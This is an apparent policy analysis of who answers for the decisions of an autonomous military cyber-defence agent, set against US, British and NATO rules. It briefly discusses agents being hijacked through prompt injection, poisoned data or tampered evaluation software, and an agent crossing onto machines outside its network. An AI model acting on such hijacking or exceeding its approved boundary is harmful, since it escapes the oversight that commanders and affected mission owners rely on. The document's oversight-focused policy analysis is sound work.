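Suppose the agent wrongly isolates the planners' server at 04:40 and the aircraft miss their slot. The audit trail will contain the command and the agent's stated confidence, but not who should answer for the outage. At least three people had some power over the server's defence, and it is easy to confuse what each was entitled to decide.

### Permission, command and the need for the server

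The authorizing official granted the ATO and so accepted the cybersecurity risk of running the agent. The ATO is a standing permission for the agent to operate, not an order to disconnect anything.

The network's chain of command gives orders under a power the US military calls Directive Authority for Cyberspace Operations. In the Army, this authority passes from the Secretary of Defense through Cyber Command and Army Cyber Command to the general in charge of the Network Enterprise Technology Command (NETCOM), according to the U.S. Army's *Updated Amplifying Guidance for Army Authorizing Officials* (2025). An agent that isolates a server is using some of this authority, so it should need a commander's standing order as well as an authorization to operate (ATO).

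The mission owner is the commander whose work depends on the server, in this case the head of the air planners. This person may have no authority over the network but knows how much harm an outage would do, which is *D* in the decision rule.

All three can be sensible and still disagree.

| Situation | Authorizing official | Network commander | Air planners' commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspicious login at 04:40, with the plan due at 04:45 | The agent must ask first, because the authorisation requires it | Isolate now, because the same account has just appeared at two other bases | Leave the server on until the plan is out |
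| Engineers have just retrained the agent | Let it only advise until someone has tested it | Keep it acting, because attacks are heavy | Switch it off, because it cut us off by mistake last month |
| An intruder is certainly altering the plan | Isolation is within the accepted risk | Leave the server connected and watch where the intruder goes next | Isolate now, because a false plan is worse than none |

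The network commander and the planners swap positions in the last row, so engineers could not simply program the agent to side with one of them.

On an Army network, authorizing officials must comply with orders that the network commander gives under the directive authority. The mission owner can object, but the two bodies that review such concerns are unlikely to meet in the five minutes before a plan is due. Under the Army's guidance, operational concerns go to a strategy board, and cybersecurity risks that stay high go to a three-star-level council.

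When a system first connects to an Army network, a network authorizing official compares the cybersecurity risk of connecting it with the risk to the mission of keeping it off. This is much like comparing *H* with *D*, but the official does it on an ordinary working day, while the answer for the planners' server changes at dawn.

The Army has also given two of these powers to one person, the NETCOM general, who can issue orders and is the authorizing official for the Army's network as a whole, although individual systems have their own authorizing officials. The general can therefore make the permission and the standing order consistent. But the person who most wants a fast defence then also decides how much risk it may bring to the network, and the air planners are no better represented than before.

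### What it would mean for an agent to assume risk

"Right now, today, humans are all responsible for risk," Army Lieutenant General Eubank said in August 2026, according to DefenseScoop. He added that his command had let no agent assume risk on its own behalf. His staff discuss every day which limits to put on the agents. According to AFCEA, they ask whether a human should respond to each risk or an agent could.

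Eubank was describing current practice and did not rule out a change. The daily discussion would make little sense if the answer always had to be "a human".

"Assuming risk" could simply mean doing something that may turn out badly. In that sense, agents already assume some risk. If an agent searches a server's logs, finds nothing and moves on, the network is exposed to whatever the agent missed, unless the person who checks its work repeats the whole search.

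It could also mean deciding how much risk is acceptable. Software can calculate a threshold from *D* and *H*, but someone has to decide what an hour of lost planning is worth compared with a stolen plan. An agent could estimate those values from past decisions, but it would then copy the priorities of the people who made those decisions.

The third possible meaning is answering for the result. A commander who makes the wrong decision may have to explain it to an inquiry and may lose the command. Engineers can retrain an agent or switch it off, which may prevent a repeat. But the agent loses nothing it was trusted with, and the squadron whose aircraft stayed on the ground still has nobody to hold to account.

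Existing rules already prevent an agent from being formally responsible, since only an authorizing official, who must work for the government, can accept a system's security risk. Eubank's staff could let an agent act alone without making it responsible for anything. His statement is therefore compatible with far more autonomy than his command now allows. How much it would mean in practice depends on whether the responsible person knew what the agent was likely to do and could have stopped it.

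### Answering for a threshold

The obvious person to answer for such a decision is whoever set the confidence threshold. Suppose the network commander lets the agent isolate servers when it is at least 75 per cent confident. Over a year it isolates 40 servers, with an average stated confidence of 90 per cent. If that confidence is accurate, about four of the isolations will be mistakes.

The commander did not choose any of the four, but signed the order when it was possible to predict roughly how many there would be. It seems fair to hold the commander responsible for them. Officers already answer for standing orders that other people carry out while the officers are asleep.

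Twelve or more mistakes, however, would have less than one chance in 2,000 of occurring if the agent's confidence were accurate and its errors independent. If twelve did occur, either the errors had a common cause, such as a bad update, or somebody had given the commander a wrong figure. Blaming the threshold would then overlook the real cause.

| Why the agent wrongly isolated the server | Who could have prevented it | Record that would help to settle it |
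|---|---|---|
| It was 80 per cent confident, and such alerts are right 80 per cent of the time | The commander who set the threshold | A signed order that states the expected number of mistakes |
| It was 80 per cent confident, but such alerts are right only 40 per cent of the time | Whoever checked its calibration | Test results for cases near the threshold |
| It did not know that an operation had begun | The planner who should have updated the schedule | The schedule's change log |
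| Engineers had released a new model without testing it | The manager who approved the release | The list of model versions and tests |
| An analyst approved the request after 90 seconds | Whoever decided how many requests one analyst should handle | The number of requests that hour |

The wrong person is most likely to be blamed in the case in the last row. An inquiry could easily blame the analyst, whose name is on the approval, although somebody else had made careful checking impossible. Human approval would then protect senior officers from blame, but the planners would still be exposed to outages.

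Officers also change posts, and a commander who inherits a threshold from a predecessor may not know that it exists. Requiring each new commander to sign the threshold again or change it would be a simple way to keep the current commander answerable for it.

A harder problem is that commanders who answer only for outages have a good reason to set the threshold at 99 per cent. The agent will then do very little, and someone else will have to answer for the intrusions it doesn't stop. Carroll described a similar incentive for authorizing officials, so this bias affects decisions before the agent is approved.

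The Pentagon has tried to correct this bias in its defences against drones. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up their approval. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026), commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Each approval hurdle gets a responsible owner and a deadline, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

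A similar rule for cyber defence would at least identify who refused approval, but it would not set the agent's threshold. The drone memo speeds up approvals but does not change the rules on operational use.

### Where defending one's own network ends

So far the agent has acted only on the military's own network. Joint Publication 3-12, the US Joint Chiefs' doctrine for cyberspace operations, calls this an internal defensive measure. It distinguishes this from a "response action", which takes place outside the defended network without the permission of the affected system's owner. A response action needs a properly coordinated military order, and some could amount to a use of force.

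Whether an action is internal or external depends on where it happens and who has agreed to it. If the agent blocks traffic from the computer an intruder is using, it acts internally, even though the intruder will notice. If it logs into that computer to delete the stolen credentials, it acts externally, although its purpose is just as defensive. The computer may belong to a dentist in a neutral country who doesn't know an intruder is using it. The dentist's government might well object, and governments disagree about whether an intrusion that breaks nothing violates another state's sovereignty.

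Some cases are less obvious. A decoy file on the planners' server is an internal measure, but if the file contains code that runs on the thief's computer and reports back, it acts on somebody else's machine. Commercial clouds are also hard to classify. The Army counts those that hold its data as part of its network. It can disable its own account in such a cloud, but the hardware belongs to a company and may serve other customers.

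An agent that follows an intruder from one computer to the next could cross the boundary with no sign that it had. The safest arrangement is not to let the agent judge where the boundary lies. The tools that carry out its commands can block any command aimed at equipment not on an approved list, and an official can check a list much more easily than an agent's understanding of international law.

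The Pentagon wants more cyber activity that goes beyond defence. In *On CYBERCOM Posture*, Katherine Sutton (2026), the assistant secretary responsible for cyber policy, told the House Armed Services Committee that a purely defensive posture was "no longer sufficient". She also expected AI to automate work "in lower risk areas" so that specialists could concentrate on harder tasks, which is close to Hermann's plan and much less than autonomous retaliation.

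Targeting doctrine, which covers how US forces decide what to attack, goes further. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that a revision approved in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both may be accurate, since the official was describing the present and the revision describes a possible future. But the doctrine is poor support for letting an agent isolate the planners' server, because choosing an enemy target and disconnecting one's own computer differ in the legal questions they raise and the harm they can do.

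### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not govern the agent on the planners' server, although people often cite it in arguments about military AI. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of the directive, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" and separately excludes any system that is not a weapon system.

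The previous version of the policy also exempted cyber weapons, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an earlier analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Contrary to a common misunderstanding, the analysis adds, that version did not require a human in the loop even for missiles and drones.

President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest public one.

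The directive is still a useful comparison. It requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. If changes to the algorithms take a later version outside the original approval, it must go through the reviews again. This rule on retraining is firmer than the one in the Pentagon's AI cybersecurity guide.

Weapons that protect bases from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle can skip the senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. Project Griffin is the nearest cyber equivalent. But unlike a gun that shoots down enemy missiles, a defensive cyber agent mostly acts on its own side's computers, so its worst mistakes may be more like friendly fire.

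Where the directive does not apply, the agent is still subject to the rules on authorisation, incident response and AI-enabled software, and to any orders from its commander. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, also apply to AI more widely. They keep personnel responsible for the use of AI and require that personnel be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not specify which person is responsible, or for which part of the result.

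A 2021 memo added six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the GAO published a review of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from four of the ten said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO's review director said the tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were in early stages, but an air planner should not count on the tenets to protect the server.

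NSPM-11 also ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and that policy could cover the agent more directly. The memorandum's clause holding commanders accountable "at every level of command" concerns civil liberties, privacy and unlawful surveillance, so it does not settle who answers for an outage.

Congress may add its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". That wording would probably not cover the agent, because disconnecting one's own server is hardly a use of force. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which would be valuable if it included wrongful isolations. Congress had still not agreed on the defence bill in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The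 National Security Outlook* (2026).

A new autonomous weapon generally needs senior approval at two stages. An agent that could ground a whole squadron by mistake needs an ATO and a performance benchmark that its own organisation may have chosen. But none of these public rules requires a similar senior review of the agent's authority to act.

### Networks with hundreds of owners

Many military networks have far more than the one commander and one set of planners assumed so far. Roughly 600 organisations connect to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a classified network. In August 2026, Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, warned that agencies need clearly defined limits on what autonomous systems may do there, because the effects of one system's actions could otherwise spread to every connected network (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

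Mathew was warning about a possibility, but the arithmetic supports his warning. If every pair of organisations needed its own agreement about what their agents may do to each other, 600 organisations would need 179,700 agreements. The only practical answer is a common agreement that suits members with very different missions.

Harm is also harder to notice when many organisations share it. Suppose an agent wrongly blocks a shared login service for ten minutes, and each of 600 organisations loses 0.1 units on the scale used for the planners' server. The total is 60 units, twice the harm of cutting the planners off during an operation, but no single organisation loses enough to have much reason to complain. Someone would need to add up the losses across the whole network before setting the agent's limits.

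People already cause this kind of trouble. At the same event, Douglas Cossa, chief information officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, described unauthorised or uncoordinated changes by employees as a recurring problem. Agencies could require agents to follow the same approval process, but a process built for people may take days, and agents are meant to act in seconds.

Allied networks also raise a question of sovereignty. Suppose British officers share the air plan and keep a copy on a British server. If the American agent isolates that server without British permission, it has acted outside its own network, even though both countries are fighting the same intruder.

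Allies also describe the human role differently. The British standard is "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles say that "clear human responsibility shall apply", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A commander who has signed off on the agent's threshold might satisfy NATO's wording, but an analyst who reviews the agent's overnight isolations the next morning may not be providing the oversight the British standard requires.

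A workable rule would let each country's agent act only on its own side of the connection. The American agent could cut the link to the British server, tell the British defenders why and leave the server to them. The British planners would still lose part of the shared plan, perhaps when they most need it. So before the operation starts, their commander needs a say in when the American agent may cut the link.

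## Who writes the standards

The American and British commanders could agree that the agent may cut the link between their servers only when it is at least 75 per cent confident of an attack. They would have to choose that number themselves, because no public American, British or NATO standard appears to set one for autonomous cyber defence. US law and policy contain much more on protecting an AI system from enemy takeover than on how often an uncompromised system may be wrong.

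### From a law to an official's signature

In the United States, a requirement passes through five levels before it affects the agent on the planners' server. Prompt injection is a convenient example because Congress has named it in law.

1. **Law.** The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. The act for fiscal 2026 lists prompt injection among the threats that the Pentagon's AI security policy must address.
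2. **Department policy.** The Pentagon writes an instruction for all its organisations, which might tell them to treat any text from outsiders as untrusted.
3. **Technical controls.** Engineers need something they can build and assessors can check. One control might keep the user names in failed logins away from the language model.
4. **Contract.** The supplier agrees to build the control and hand over the test results.
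5. **Authorisation.** The authorizing official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

A limit on wrongful isolations could follow the same route, but Congress has not begun that process. Anyone who wants such a limit has to start at a level below Congress, as the Army did when it asked Project Griffin's bidders for adjustable confidence thresholds and let administrators set the values.

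Turning a policy into contract language can be slow even when leaders are clear about what they want. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only AI language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued detailed rules that December, and the Pentagon sent its buyers standard contract language on 20 October 2026, almost 15 months after the order, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The budget office's rules don't apply to national security systems, so they may never affect a military cyber defender, but they are an example of a finished requirement. Suppliers know which documents to provide, and an agency can end the contract of a supplier that refuses to correct a fault.

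A requirement's force also depends on whether it is in department policy or in statute. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery (GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*). If a rule limited an agent to one wrongful isolation a month, the board could waive it if it were department policy, but not if Congress had put it in law.

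### What Congress required in the 2026 act

President Trump signed the 2026 act on 18 December 2025. Three of its sections bear directly on AI defenders.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to develop and implement a security policy for all its AI. The policy must cover prompt injection, model tampering, data leaks and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". That wording covers the hijacking that worries Hermann. But an agent that mistakes the administrator for an intruder without any enemy involvement has been neither corrupted nor manipulated, so the tests might not cover its mistake.

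The same section required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well the Pentagon's existing AI security practices work, where the gaps are, and which commercial tools could protect AI systems while they run.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework that covers poisoned data, tampering and theft, then change its procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. The section defines the protected technology broadly, including a model's parameters, its training data and the software that evaluates whether the model is trustworthy. Protecting the evaluation software would matter for the planners' server if an enemy altered the test program so that a bad agent passed.

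The department must weigh the security benefits of these rules against how much they slow AI down. In *The NDAA*, a legal analysis, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) doubt that it will weigh the two evenly. They cite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January memo on AI strategy, which told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

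Section 1533 comes closest to setting an error rate. It creates a team, led by the chief digital and AI officer, to write a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework must include performance standards and testing procedures, and the depth of each assessment must depend on the risk of the model's final use. The team could therefore require stricter tests for an agent that isolates servers than for one that summarises emails.

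Congress left the numbers to the team, which Basumallik and colleagues find understandable because figures in a statute can go out of date and are hard to change. They are more critical of undefined terms such as "governance structures", and of a timetable that gives the team until June 2027 while companies release new frontier models many times a year.

They also question which systems the team must assess. A "major" AI system is one that at least 500 people in the department use in a year, excluding systems still in research or testing. Counting users works for a chatbot, but a defensive agent with only 20 administrators as users might be able to disconnect thousands of computers. The air planners who lose their server would not count as users of the agent. It is unclear whether the framework would apply to systems with fewer than 500 users.

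### What the Pentagon had delivered by December 2026

| Duty in the 2026 act | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI security policy (section 1512) | 16 June 2026 | No public version apparent |
| Report on AI security practices (section 1512) | 31 August 2026 | No public version apparent |
| Update to Congress on security rules for purchases (section 1513) | 16 June 2026 | No public version apparent |
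| The security framework and new contract rules (section 1513) | None | No public version apparent |
| Team to assess AI models (section 1533) | 1 June 2026 | No public confirmation apparent |
| Framework for assessing models (section 1533) | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessments of major AI systems (section 1533) | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

Congress set a date for an update on the purchasing rules but none for the rules themselves (fourth row), which may explain the slow progress on contracts.

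The security policy was due almost three months before the Pentagon's new instruction on military software took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction refers organisations to the AI tailoring guide of July 2025 for the security requirements of AI coding tools, so the guide was still in force. This is only slight, indirect evidence about the policy. The Pentagon may not have finished the policy by then, or the policy may build on the guide.

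One part of the policy, staff training, has made visible progress. Section 1512 calls for training in the weaknesses of AI, and in November the Pentagon described AI as a "fundamental requirement" of training for its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*).

The lack of public documents is weak evidence that nobody did the work. The department must send its reports to congressional committees, which need not publish them, and it could circulate a policy internally. Outside experts have complained about a wider loss of openness and urged the Pentagon's AI office to share as much with the public as it used to, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. A small company designing an agent to meet an internal policy may be unable to read it,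 even if an authorizing official can.

The act's mandatory timelines for authorizing officials cover platforms, services and applications hosted in the cloud, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). An agent that runs on a base's own hardware could still wait indefinitely for authorization.

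### Incident reports and 30-day deployment in the 2027 bill

Two proposals would affect a defensive agent more directly. Both are in the May 2026 text from a House Armed Services subcommittee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

The first would create a programme for reporting AI incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, goes outside its approved limits or seriously degrades a mission. Near misses also count. If the agent wrongly isolated the planners' server, the outage would qualify even though the agent had stayed within its permissions. Staff and contractors could report in good faith without retaliation. For some incidents, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct the fault and confirm that the fixes were in place before anyone used the system again.

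That would be the nearest thing in US law to a check on the quality of an agent's decisions, but it would come after the harm. It also would not produce an error rate, because the annual reports to Congress would include the number of incidents but not the number of decisions the systems had made. Readers could not tell whether twelve wrongful isolations came from a total of 40, which would be alarming, or 40,000, which would be reassuring. Adding the total number of isolations to each report would solve this with little extra work.

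Units might also stop reporting if each report took their agent out of service. The protection from retaliation covers the person who reports, but the unit still loses its agent until the correction is in place. The agent could reasonably run in shadow mode until then.

The second proposal, also numbered section 1512, aims to make new AI systems available on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release. The process would include adversarial testing, and a register would track each system's versions, performance and security. The chief digital and AI officer would have to measure how long evaluation and authorisation take, but the text requires no comparable measure of how often the systems are wrong.

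Thirty days is too short to support a limit of one wrongful isolation a month. That takes three clean months in shadow mode, and one clean month would support only a limit of three wrongful isolations a month. The proposal doesn't force anyone to give a new model authority over a server after 30 days. It covers shared platforms that serve many parts of the department and excludes those built for a single programme or mission. The more likely problem is indirect. An agent on the planners' network might call a model on a shared platform, and the platform's operators might replace that model a month after a newer one came out. Unless a rule prevented this, the agent would never run one model long enough to complete its three months.

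Neither proposal had become law by 5 December 2026. The House committee had approved both in June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. On 22 July the full House passed its bill, including the incident programme, but a week earlier the Senate had failed to start debate on its own version (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost.

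By December negotiators were close to a joint text. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a large bill to keep the government open after 11 December, and he hoped to add the defence act to it. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reported that he wanted the text out that weekend. *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (Jewish Insider, 2026) reported that some Democrats were still trying to stop money for offensive operations against Iran, an effort the House's chief appropriator rejected. This dispute could delay the AI provisions, although it is unrelated to them. Negotiators could also have changed or dropped those provisions.

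### Two Pentagon offices, each with half the problem

Hermann's two conditions, sound decisions and no hijacking, belong mainly to different Pentagon offices.

By its own description, the office of the DoW chief information officer (CIO) is responsible for the department's information systems and their cybersecurity. The CIO is therefore mainly responsible for protecting the agent from hijacking, and the same office issued the September software instruction. The chief digital and AI office, which leads the section 1533 team and publishes the Responsible AI Toolkit, is mainly responsible for the quality of the agent's decisions.

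The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. It reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The new name follows President Trump's 29 September order that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". The order defines SI as the technologies that the law calls AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A new Pentagon document about "SI agents" is therefore about ordinary AI agents, and the statutes still use the old term.

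CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* lists questions for programmes that want to know whether they are ready to use AI. The risk management part asks who the authorizing official is, whether the programme has identified its main cybersecurity risks, and whether it can respond to an AI security incident. These questions would help a programme prepare for an ATO, but an air planner would want different ones. They do not cover how often the system may be wrong or who would bear the harm.

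An earlier White House framework listed prohibited and high-risk uses of AI in national security. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* noted that the 2026 act does not order a similar list for the Pentagon. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the Biden-era memorandum behind that framework. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the new policy calls for AI that is reliable, controllable and protected from interference. Those aims are sensible, but an assessor cannot test whether an agent is reliable until someone decides how reliable it has to be.

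Congress may reorganise these offices again. The House text would have the Pentagon name a single official accountable for the security of its networks. The Senate committee's bill would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks who would also be the CIO, and would standardise the Risk Management Framework across the armed services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Either change could settle who is accountable for a hijacked agent, but it might still be unclear whether the network's owner or the AI office is accountable for an agent that makes a mistake without being hijacked.

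### NIST's overlays and the blanks in a control

Controls in NIST's catalogue often leave a value for the organisation to set. One requires a limit on consecutive failed logins but lets the organisation choose the number. DISA's security settings for Windows 10 allow no more than three. Every programme that follows them has the same limit, and an assessor can check it in seconds.

An overlay is a ready-made selection of controls for a particular kind of system, with guidance on how to apply them. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* (August 2025) proposed a set of overlays for AI, including one for single AI agents and one for several agents working together. For the planners' server, such an overlay could explain what least privilege means for software that revokes certificates, or how to check log text before a language model reads it. It could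 also set values that the controls leave open, such as the number of workstations an agent may block in an hour.

NIST planned to release the overlays one use case at a time, beginning in early fiscal 2026. It now calls the project "Control Overlays for SI Systems". In January 2026 it published an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers systems that classify or forecast, and asked for comments by 13 February. NIST still has to develop the outline into controls that an assessor can test.

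The overlays are also optional, and organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they find useful. The overlays would bind a military agent only if the Pentagon adopted them. That is fairly likely, because the framework required by section 1513 must draw on NIST's security publications as far as possible. But the overlays cover cybersecurity risk, so they would suit a common test of whether an agent can be hijacked better than a limit on the errors it makes when it has not been attacked.

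### Allied advice, JSP 936 and NATO

The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand often publish advice together, such as their guidance on AI agents. An earlier joint document, *AI Data Security* (2025), is more technical and recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from to protect against data poisoning. Both documents are advisory, so an authorizing official who ignored them would break no rule, but might find the decision hard to explain to an inquiry.

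The standards may be most useful to the planners in diplomacy. If the American and British defenders follow the same advice on recording an agent's actions, the British can investigate why the American agent cut the link. The two sides would still have to negotiate how often the agent may cut the link by mistake.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* in November 2024. The first part of this Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a directive that organisations across the ministry must follow. It covers AI throughout defence, whereas the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities. Each of the ministry's main organisations appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must consider ethics, safety, security and performance over the system's whole life.

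Britain covers these subjects in one document, which avoids some of the gaps between the Pentagon's offices. A British team could not easily argue that mistaken isolations were another office's responsibility. But JSP 936 sets no general error rate, and it could hardly set one for everything from translation software to drones. Each project has to define what counts as dependable for its own system. A senior responsible owner could set a limit of one wrongful isolation a month or ten, and either would fit the British approach well.

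The principles in NATO's 2021 AI strategy are more general. They call for clearly defined uses, testing within those uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023, but NATO does not appear to have published a standard that sets an error rate or a hijacking test for autonomous cyber defence. Even if it did, each member would have to adopt the standard through its own rules, and the American agent would still need its American ATO.

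### What each document requires

| Document | Acceptable error rate for autonomous defensive decisions | Required evidence | Test for hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 act, section 1512 | None | Testing and auditing standards, which the Pentagon must write | Names the threats but sets no test |
| 2026 act, section 1513 | None | Contractors' security practices, which the Pentagon must write | Covers poisoning and tampering but sets no test |
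| 2026 act, section 1533 | None, but performance standards are due in June 2027 | Documentation and testing procedures, also due in June 2027 | General security requirements |
| 2027 House text, incident reporting | None | Reports after harm or a near miss | None |
| 2027 House text, rapid deployment | None | Security assessment and a register of versions and performance | Adversarial testing with no stated pass mark |
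| Pentagon's AI tailoring guide | None | Security evidence, in an amount the official judges sufficient | Recommends hostile tests with no pass mark |
| Pentagon's 2026 software instruction | None, since each organisation judges its own benchmarks | Performance checks before and after deployment | Security review of code, with no test of decisions |
| NIST's proposed AI overlays | None | Evidence that the chosen controls work | Controls for AI agents planned, with no pass mark yet |
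| Allied guidance on AI agents | None | None, because it is advice | Recommends safeguards |
| JSP 936 | None, since each project defines what it needs | Evidence throughout the system's life | Requires attention to security but sets no common test |
| NATO's AI principles | None | Testing within a defined use | None |

The second column is empty largely because most of these documents cover thousands of different systems, and a single error rate for all of them would be absurd. But each document leaves the number to be set at a level below it, and the lowest level is an authorizing official who, under the tailoring guide, is not responsible for the model's performance.

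### A common threshold or a local choice

One argument for common thresholds is that programmes can otherwise choose who judges them. The Department of the Air Force has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, and Carroll found that programmes shop among them. Suppose a poor agent has a 10 per cent chance of approval from any one official. If its developers could approach 24 officials who decide independently, the chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92 per cent. Real officials are not independent and a programme cannot approach all of them, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a careful majority gives little protection if the least careful official can approve an agent for a shared network. A common minimum would give more protection because it would apply to every official.

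Common rules also let organisations combine their evidence. If ten bases ran the same version of the agent in shadow mode on similar servers and counted wrongful isolations in the same way, they could collect as much evidence in nine days as one base could in three months. That would make it much easier to test carefully and still meet the House's 30-day target. At present, one base might count only outages that someone complained about while another counts every isolation that an analyst later reversed, so nobody could combine their figures.

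The best argument for local discretion is that the right threshold for isolating a system depends on the harm an outage would do. For the planners' server, it was 10 per cent in peacetime and 75 per cent during the dawn operation. A common threshold of 50 per cent would lead to the wrong decision in both settings. In peacetime, an alert with a 40 per cent chance of being real would go unanswered, with an expected harm of 3.6 units, compared with only 0.6 for isolating the server. During the operation, an alert with a 60 per cent chance of being real would trigger isolation, with an expected harm of 12 units, compared with six for waiting. No other single threshold would give the right decision on both alerts.

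Local officials can also change a threshold quickly when the threat changes. An intruder who learned a common threshold would know how suspiciously they could behave on every network in the department before the AI defender acted. To keep rules for autonomous weapons from becoming outdated, Basumallik and colleagues propose that detailed legal requirements expire after a year or two unless Congress renews them. That would work for an AI defender too, but it would not adjust the threshold between a quiet night and an operation.

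There is a strong case for letting commanders set the number locally, but little case for local discretion over almost everything else. A standard could require every organisation to use the same decision rule and let each commander supply *D* and *H*. It could also define a wrongful isolation, require calibration checks near the threshold, and make the commander who depends on the server sign the values. Present rules don't require anyone to write down *D*. If they did, a reviewer could see that one air base had put it at 30 and another at 3 for the same kind of server, and ask why. There might be a good reason, such as a spare server at the second base.

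Hijacking is a better subject for a common test, because text that hijacks an agent on an office network will probably hijack the same agent in an operations centre. A shared team of attackers could test every agent before it gained authority to act. The team could change its methods often enough that developers could not simply train agents to pass the test. Local officials could add to the common minimum but not lower it.

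The section 1533 team is the obvious body to write both parts, since it includes the AI office, the CIO's staff and the services' buyers. Unless it considers systems outside the 500-user definition, it could meet its June 2027 deadline without assessing the agent on the planners' server.
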